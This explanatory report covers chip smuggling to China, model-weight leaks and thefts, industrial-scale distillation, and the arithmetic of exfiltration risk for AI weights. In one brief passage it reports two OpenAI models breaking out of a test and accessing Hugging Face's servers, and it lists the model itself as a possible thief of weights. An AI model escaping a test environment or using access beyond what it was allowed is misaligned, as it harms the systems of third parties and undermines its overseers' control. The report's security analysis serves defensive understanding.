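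The estimate of 660,000 comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth. Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. It estimated the total in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate suppliers and from chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, it listed publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the chips in its largest case, involving the American server maker Supermicro, got there. For the next largest, involving a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, it assumed anything from none to all. It then took off about 20% for inaccurate reporting and assumed, as its middle value, that a quarter of all diversion comes to light.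 Taking the midpoint for each of the two large cases gives a simplified version of the calculation:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

The full simulation has a median of 530,000. The calculation depends most on the share of diversion that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25%. A share of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give about 190,000. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling or for spies.

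The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. After allowing for buyers who bypass the sellers, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

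Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, produced a third estimate by extending the CNAS figures into 2025. Epoch AI converted all three to the same unit:

| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums of the yearly figures because medians don't add up exactly. The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three.

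### What trade records add

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Supermicro case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion. If every server in the gap carried AI chips at that price:

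(3.8 − 0.6) ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents

That would be a little over a quarter of the estimated total, from one country.

However, trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as a Taiwanese import in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which nobody needs to smuggle. Nanos and his colleagues think many of the servers contain AI chips because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each.

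They find at least about $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for the whole period up to the end of 2025. The conversion is crude because prices change and some of the servers may be ordinary ones, but it gives no reason to think smuggling has slowed.

Researchers who look for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian records alone. The group also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate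 the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

### Is the leak 3% or a third?

The same 660,000 H100-equivalents can be a small or a large share:

| Compared with | Approximate size, in H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | 20 million | 3% |
| All AI chips outside the United States | 5.6 million | 12% |
| Computing power available to China, including rented chips abroad | 2.8 million | 24% |
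| All AI chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.9 million | 35% |
| AI chips that China bought legally or made itself | 1.2 million | 55% |

The figures for the world and for China with rented chips come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes the world figure from Epoch AI. The second row uses Epoch AI's finding that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, leaving 28% of 20 million. The last two rows follow from its statement that the alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made. The shares are approximate because the totals come from different dates and methods. The third row's share alone could be anywhere from 14% to 37%, because ChinaTalk's range for that row is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

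The smuggled share of the world's chips measures how much of the supply the controls failed to contain, and the smuggled shares of China's chips measure how much that failure helped the buyers. Smuggling was important to them because the H20s they had legally imported before the 2025 ban had the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s, a third of the smuggled amount.

CNAS used yet another denominator, the computing power that China acquired in 2024. Its median estimates were that smuggled chips made up 10% of the capacity for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the capacity for running them (range 1% to 30%). The same smuggled chips make up different shares because some chips are better suited to training models and others to running them.

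The chance that a smuggling attempt succeeds would be closest to a test of the controls, but none of these shares measures it. It can't be calculated from Epoch AI's list, which leaves out known failures. A low share of the world's chips could therefore mean that officials stop most smugglers, or that most buyers never deal with smugglers. A 3% leak would also mean something quite different for model weights, which can be copied as a single file.

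### How the chips get to China

Two cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or 89%. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a false end user, a company that orders goods as though it will use them itself. Prosecutors say this company, called Company-1 in the indictment, had nowhere near the capacity to store or use what it ordered, and that brokers sent most of the servers on to China.

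The indictment gives a value for only some of the servers that reached China, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. This is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion, although other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half arrived. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public. Other investigations may be under way, which is one reason to expect the count for 2025 to grow.

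Megaspeed is the other large case, and the evidence there is weaker. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or 37%

Like a prison headcount, this check reveals a shortfall but not where the missing chips went. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating and that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque, with possible links to China.

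Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, until 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal.

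Some of the smaller cases are better established. Hao Global, the company in a federal investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, made a plea deal, from which Epoch AI infers that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. That number is firmer than the two large ones, but it is only about 1% of the chips on the list. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Epoch AI appears to list this case as two entries, $140 million for a man called Li Ming and $250 million for a company called Aperia, since the amounts add up to the same total.

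Many shipments are much less elaborate. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used overseas shell companies and several distributors, and labelled boxes as tea or toys. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Such an inspection does not necessarily check whether the chips are allowed to be there, and Epoch AI lists these chips as successfully diverted.

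Smuggling profits can be large. One seller in Epoch AI's list bought servers for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million, while another paid $180 million and received $230 million. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, compared with a yearly BIS enforcement budget of $55 million.

Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the ban on the H20 was in force. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the United States lifted the ban. Some buyers may have switched from legal chips to smuggled ones during the ban, much as prison smugglers may switch routes. Nobody has good enough monthly figures to tell how much the ban increased smuggling.

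### Renting the chips instead

A company that only needs computing power can rent it abroad instead of smuggling chips. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had previously rented through a Singapore-registered subsidiary, until the Malaysian data centre asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny.

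ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents suggests that remote access is a major route, since it and domestic companies provide most of the total. Epoch AI excludes rented chips from its smuggling estimate because renting was generally legal. However, the November 2026 rule requires data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold to obtain a licence within 90 days, except for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. If customers keep renting without one, the official leak will grow even though their behaviour has not changed.

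The new rule still leaves at least one gap. Nanos and his colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Do the controls work anyway?

Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. In 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, although six news outlets had by then reported smuggling on a large scale. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, which may be true even if the chips leaked, because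 customers can lie to a seller that follows the rules.

His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but not how much it matters. China has plenty of energy for data centres and is short of chips, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the export controls. They used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which allows a comparison with the smuggled total:

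660,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ 8 sites the size of Horinger

81,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.16 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2

660,000 ÷ 1.16 million ≈ 57% of Colossus 2

All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would thus have filled eight of Huawei's largest sites, or a little over half of one American site a year later. They are also spread among many buyers. Sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a company can't easily train a large model on chips that belong to hundreds of others. But the largest diversions may have supplied much bigger clusters, and the public evidence doesn't show who ended up with those servers.

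It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Before they began, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, so Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought far more Nvidia chips without the controls. But the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, which limits what Huawei can produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That supports the view that controls can hold a competitor back even if they leak.

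In a Rhodium Group scenario for stricter enforcement, the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power rises from 6 to 12. The scenario combines an end to smuggling with limits on remote access and the withdrawal of H200 licences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the leak.

Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so these exports would be between four and five times the smuggled total. Huang and others who favour looser controls argue that strict ones push China to develop its own chips faster. If they are right, controls that work well now could leave the United States with less influence later, and a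 count of smuggled chips wouldn't measure that effect.

### Why the largest chipmaking machines are harder to divert

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories use to print the finest circuits. Each machine is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and depends on ASML's engineers and spare parts. ASML has never delivered one to China, and there is no publicly known case of anyone diverting a complete machine there.

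If these machines leaked as chips do, somebody would probably have noticed. Suppose that 250 are in use, which is the right order of magnitude, and that each had the same 3.3% chance of ending up in China as a unit of the world's AI computing power:

250 × 0.033 ≈ 8 diverted machines

0.967<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.0002, or a 0.02% chance of none

A thief could in principle have hidden a stolen ASML machine, but the customer would have stopped needing service for it and ASML would be unable to locate it. Chinese chip manufacturing is also consistent with no diverted machines being in regular production. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5–7 nanometre-class processes, which manufacturers can reach with older equipment. This is weaker evidence, because a single machine in a laboratory might not affect production for years.

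A chip has none of these protections. It fits in a suitcase, many companies resell it, and it works without servicing by Nvidia. CNAS proposes adding software that lets owners prove their chips aren't in China, and requiring regular proof as a condition of export. The seller could then keep checking on its chips, as ASML does through servicing. A smuggler could still take a chip across a border and stop responding, but officials would then know which buyer to question.

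### The rule that covered model weights

The United States also briefly had an export control written specifically for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a classification, 4E091, for certain model weights. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

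The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed the classification for weights. BIS states that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there are no violations to count and no leak rate for weights to compare with the one for chips. The Diffusion Rule would mainly have restricted the companies that own the weights, by making them apply for a licence before sending a copy abroad. It would not have made it harder to steal weights or to imitate a model through its public interface.

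The government has since applied export restrictions to particular models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 30 June 2026 after a national security review. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The restrictions therefore affected who could use the models. A company can turn that access off and on without moving the weights.

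## What has happened to model weights so far?

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading AI company's closed weights (weights the company keeps to itself) is publicly known. Several other models have leaked, mostly after their owners gave copies to outsiders. The leading companies' clean record is too short to be very reassuring. About 20 company-years without a known theft is still consistent with a true rate as high as 15% per company per year, or higher if some thefts have stayed secret.

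### The models that leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. Meta asked some websites to remove their copies, but by then anyone who wanted the files could get them. The largest version had 65 billion parameters:

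65,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 130 gigabytes

That is about a fifteenth the size of the two-terabyte file in the first section. An egress limit of one megabyte per second would have delayed its transfer by a day and a half, compared with 23 days for the larger file.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model from the French company Mistral to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had put a watermark in it, a hidden mark that can show where a public copy came from. A watermark can't bring the copy back, and it doesn't help if the thief keeps the file private. In 2024 RAND counted one such case, "arguably two", presumably LLaMA and the Mistral model.

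| Date | Model | Cause | How much the owner lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator | Intrusion into the company's code repositories | A commercial model, adapted from one that anybody could download |
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Shared with many outsiders, then posted | Control over who could use it |
| January 2024 | An early Mistral model | Passed on by a customer's employee | An older model, in compressed form |
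| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Posted early, cause never explained | One day, since Meta gave the model away the next day |

Only the NovelAI case was a break-in, and NovelAI was a small company with far less to spend on security than OpenAI or Google. In the LLaMA and Mistral cases, the person who posted the file didn't need to break into the owner's systems, because the owner had already given copies to outsiders. Both cases are more like a prisoner failing to return from temporary release than an escape. They are good evidence that a company takes a risk each time it hands its weights to another organisation, but they provide very little evidence of how well it protects the copies it keeps.

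There is no public case of an employee taking a leading company's closed weights, and no clear case of a company publishing such weights by accident. However, one accidental leak was large enough to have included a model's weights. Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that people could download some open image-recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords and backups of two employees' computers. That is as much data as 19 two-terabyte models. The link stayed up for almost three years, until the security company Wiz reported it in June 2023.

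### A microphone at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

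The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, after a listening device was found in one of the company's conference rooms. The room had no camera when the device was planted, but ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes footage from elsewhere in the building that showed him near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

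Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, citing Wall Street Journal coverage). Prosecutors and the defense disagree about whether a foreign government was involved. According to a prosecution memo described in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026), he had been days from leaving for Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out after his arrest. His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a trip during his paternity leave. They also said that the official was related to his wife by marriage (凤凰网, 2026).

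Judge Alex Tse kept the Saudi engineer in custody in October but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026), so it would be too early to count the case as espionage.

If the allegation is true, an employee got a microphone into one of OpenAI's most sensitive rooms and left it there for two days. A microphone can't record a trillion parameters, but it can pick up know-how and perhaps details that would help a later thief, such as who has access to the weights. The microphone was also a physical object that staff could find, an advantage OpenAI would lack against someone copying a file.

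### An intrusion at Anthropic

In late October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, so the agents were acting for people who intended to report what they found. That was not true of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test and accessed Hugging Face's servers, as described in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

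The fullest account of what Cathedral reached is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report:

| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Model weights |
| Details of salaries and job offers | Code for the AI systems |
| Staff chats about advanced models | Customers' messages to the models |
| Some business contacts and basic user account records | The models' replies |

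Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and only then turned to the outside tools. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out much of the effort. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the bare minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

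Both companies' accounts can be true. Anthropic's own software held out against one small company for a few days, which is mildly encouraging, but RAND assumed that a criminal gang would spend several months on an operation and an intelligence agency a year. Because Cathedral held back, we can't tell from the test whether a hostile intruder could have got from the business systems to the weights. An intruder could plausibly find a password or the name of a useful colleague in staff chats.

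### Stealing the know-how

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Google didn't question him until December 2023. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

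Ding took designs, and his method would hardly have worked for weights. If each PDF held one megabyte, a two-terabyte model would have needed two million of them. But the case shows that an insider at a company with excellent engineers could copy secrets for months without anybody stopping him. Such secrets are valuable on their own. GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets* reports that leading Chinese scientists see algorithms as one of their country's main weaknesses in AI.

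### Getting the capability without the file

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The rival writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher"), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the "student") to produce the same answers. If an answer consists of the words w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, … w<sub>n</sub>, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

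L = −[log p(w<sub>1</sub>) + log p(w<sub>2</sub>) + … + log p(w<sub>n</sub>)]

Here p(w<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the student assigns to word i given the prompt and the earlier words. L falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answer. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher's, and it may be worse than the teacher at anything the prompts didn't cover.

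Training a model to imitate another model's answers can be very cheap. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University spent less than $500 to get 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model. In the team's own small comparison, people preferred the new model's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. The requests were fairly simple, so the new model had learned to answer like the OpenAI model but might not match it on hard problems. The team also needed LLaMA as a starting point.

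The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, say that Chinese companies now do this on a far larger scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names six of them: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

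The advisory describes several ways the Chinese firms got around the American companies' restrictions. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the user is, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another within seconds, faster than prison smugglers could change routes.

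An egress limit designed to protect weights would do little against this, because answers to customers have to leave the building. One billion tokens at about four bytes each come to:

1,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a two-terabyte file

The agencies instead advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and usage, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data.

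The advisory's main claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The volumes alone don't establish that. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 1% of the total. But a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked answers than from ordinary web text, as the Stanford experiment suggests. An outsider would need to compare the same model trained with and without the distilled data to know how much it contributed.

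Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already released publicly. These oddities don't undermine the general finding, which fits the companies' own earlier complaints. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation earlier in the year.

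Some of the clean record on theft may be due to a lack of serious attempts, as with prisoners who never try to escape. A company that can buy most of what it wants by distilling a model through a customer account has less reason to risk stealing the weights. If American companies get better at blocking distillation, theft could become more attractive. However, a spy agency can't use distillation to get an exact copy of a model, or to copy one that is too dangerous for its owner to sell.

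### How much a clean record proves

A lab-year here means one company guarding a leading closed model for one year. The count depends on who qualifies and when the clock starts. Starting from each company's first prominent closed model gives about 6.5 years for OpenAI (GPT-3, June 2020), 4.7 for Google (PaLM, April 2022), 3.7 for Anthropic (Claude, March 2023) and 3.1 for xAI (Grok, November 2023):

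6.5 + 4.7 + 3.7 + 3.1 = 18 lab-years

Including a few more companies would bring this to around 20. Suppose that thefts happen independently at an average rate of λ per lab-year. By the Poisson formula used earlier for prison escapes, the chance of no thefts in n lab-years is e<sup>−λn</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05

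λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 20 lab-years, the bound is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 thefts per lab-year, or about 15% a year. (The chance of at least one theft in a year is slightly lower, at 1 − e<sup>−0.15</sup> = 14%, because a company could be robbed twice.) Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 300 lab-years without a theft, or 60 years for five companies.

The 15% is an upper bound, not a forecast. The chance of 20 clean lab-years would be 98% at a true rate of 0.1% a year, and still 37% at 5% a year.

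The calculation also treats all years alike. In 2020 few people outside the field had heard of GPT-3, and foreign intelligence services had much less reason to want it than they have to want today's models. Early years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence about the present, even if the companies' security has improved since.

### Thefts that nobody reports

The arithmetic so far assumes that every theft becomes public. But a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may say nothing. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but didn't tell the public, who learned of the breach when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

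If only a share d of thefts becomes public, the clean record limits the rate of public thefts, which is λ × d. The bound on all thefts is therefore 3 ÷ (n × d):

| Clean lab-years | Every theft becomes public | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

These are upper bounds on the number of thefts per lab-year. Epoch AI assumed that a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light. If the same were true of weight thefts, 20 lab-years without a known theft couldn't rule out a theft at each company about every 20 months. Nobody knows what share of weight thefts comes to light, and it probably depends on the thief. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came to light because somebody posted the files publicly. An intelligence service would have strong reason to keep its copy secret.

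Even if every theft eventually becomes public, delay weakens the record further. The CIA took about a year to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. If news of a stolen model took as long, we could not yet count the past 12 months as evidence. Excluding those months for four companies reduces 20 lab-years to 16 and raises the bound from 15% to 19%.

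## How closely do these settings resemble a data centre holding weights?

Prisons, classified systems and chip controls each resemble only part of guarding weights. Sending weights out over a network is most like a prison escape, because the file is large and the company can measure what leaves. Carrying them out on a memory card is more like smuggling contraband. Classified systems are the closest match overall, because thieves there also copy files and leave the originals behind.

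| | Prisons | Classified systems | Chip controls | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of flow | Phones in, prisoners out | Out | Out, to forbidden buyers | Out |
| Size of the item | A phone fits in a pocket, a prisoner doesn't | From a remembered fact to terabytes of files | From one chip in a suitcase to thousands of servers | About two terabytes |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
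| Tolerable failures | Many phones, very few escapes | Depends on the secret | A few per cent of the supply | No complete copies |
| Who attacks | Prisoners, their friends and gangs | Foreign intelligence services, employees with a cause or a grievance | Traders and the companies they supply | Criminals, rivals, foreign intelligence services, perhaps the model itself |
| What insiders gain | Cash, about $1,000 a package in Texas | Usually no money, in cases since 1990 | Profits of up to tens of millions of dollars | Unknown, but a state could pay millions |
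| How soon anyone notices | Phones when a search finds them, prisoners within hours | Months to decades, if ever | Months or years, if ever | Possibly never |

### Sending the file or carrying it

Two terabytes of weights are easy to carry out on a drive but slow to send over the network. If an egress limit holds the connection to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes 23 days, and the company can count the bytes leaving just as officers count prisoners. The very low escape rate for Category A prisoners is therefore relevant to theft over the network, provided that the company actually counts the bytes.

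However, a file can leave in pieces, unlike a prisoner. At 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to copy out, and a limit on the size of each transfer would not prevent it. The company has to add up everything that leaves over several months, and measure it where there is little other traffic. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes each, would send out four terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the model. Theft would be hard to detect in that traffic, but could be much easier to detect at the machines that store the weights.

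On the physical path, the item is as small as contraband. Memory cards the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, and a guard searching employees for one has much the same job as a prison officer searching for a phone. The relevant rates are those for contraband and for staff who smuggle. But those rates describe only the walk through the gate, and the thief must fill the card first. At 100 megabytes per second:

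2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes per second = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

For all that time, the card has to stay in a machine that can read the whole file. Manning and Snowden had machines that could write to removable media. A company that disables the ports on its servers can stop the theft at this stage, so smuggling rates probably overstate its risk. They are a better guide for a company that leaves the ports open and relies on searching people. A thief could also take a drive that already holds the weights, but an inventory would reveal that it was missing, and good encryption would make the drive useless.

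Thieves can choose their path. RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories, and warns that strong protection against one category doesn't protect against the others. Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% over the network and 2% by memory card, and the two are independent:

1 − (0.999 × 0.98) = 0.021, or 2.1%

Eliminating the network risk would only reduce the total to 2%, so the escape rate is the right comparison for a whole company only if the company has also addressed the risk from the cards.

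### How much failure each setting can tolerate

A prison that stops 95% of phones has done well, because if people try to bring in 1,000, only 50 arrive and the prisoners have to share them. A chip control that leaks 5% may still work, because each smuggled chip adds only one chip's worth of computing. But a thief who gets one complete copy of the weights has the whole model and gains nothing from a second copy.

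A 95% success rate would therefore be poor protection for weights, since the chance of a loss builds up with every attempt. To keep it below 1% over 20 independent attempts, the company would have to stop a share s of them, where:

s<sup>20</sup> = 0.99

s = 0.99<sup>1/20</sup> = 0.9995

That means letting through no more than about one attempt in 2,000.

The same all-or-nothing quality helps the defender somewhat. A single stolen page of a classified report may be useful, but a tenth of a weights file is nearly worthless because the model's computation passes through every layer. A company that interrupts a transfer early has therefore lost very little. This protection weakens towards the end of the transfer, since a thief who lacks only a small part of the file might be able to repair the model with further training.

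"Total failure" also describes containment, not the harm that follows. Losing a model that is about to become freely available, as Llama 3.1 was, does its owner little harm, but losing one that the company considers too dangerous to release could be a disaster.

### Why guarding weights may be easier than running a prison

About 87,300 people live in the prisons of England and Wales, and many of them want drugs or phones and have plenty of time to arrange deliveries. A data centre has no residents, only staff who go home to their own phones, and most of them have no use for a copy of the weights.

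Few staff at an AI company need to read the weights file. Researchers and engineers use models constantly, but RAND points out that most of this work doesn't require unrestricted access to the full weights. A company can let staff send requests to a model through an interface without giving them the file, whereas prison officers can't do their jobs without meeting prisoners.

Engineers at AI companies earn several times as much as Texas prison officers, which should help too, because a bribe would have to be far larger to tempt them. But higher pay offers little protection against someone acting from conviction or divided loyalty, like some of the spies Herbig studied.

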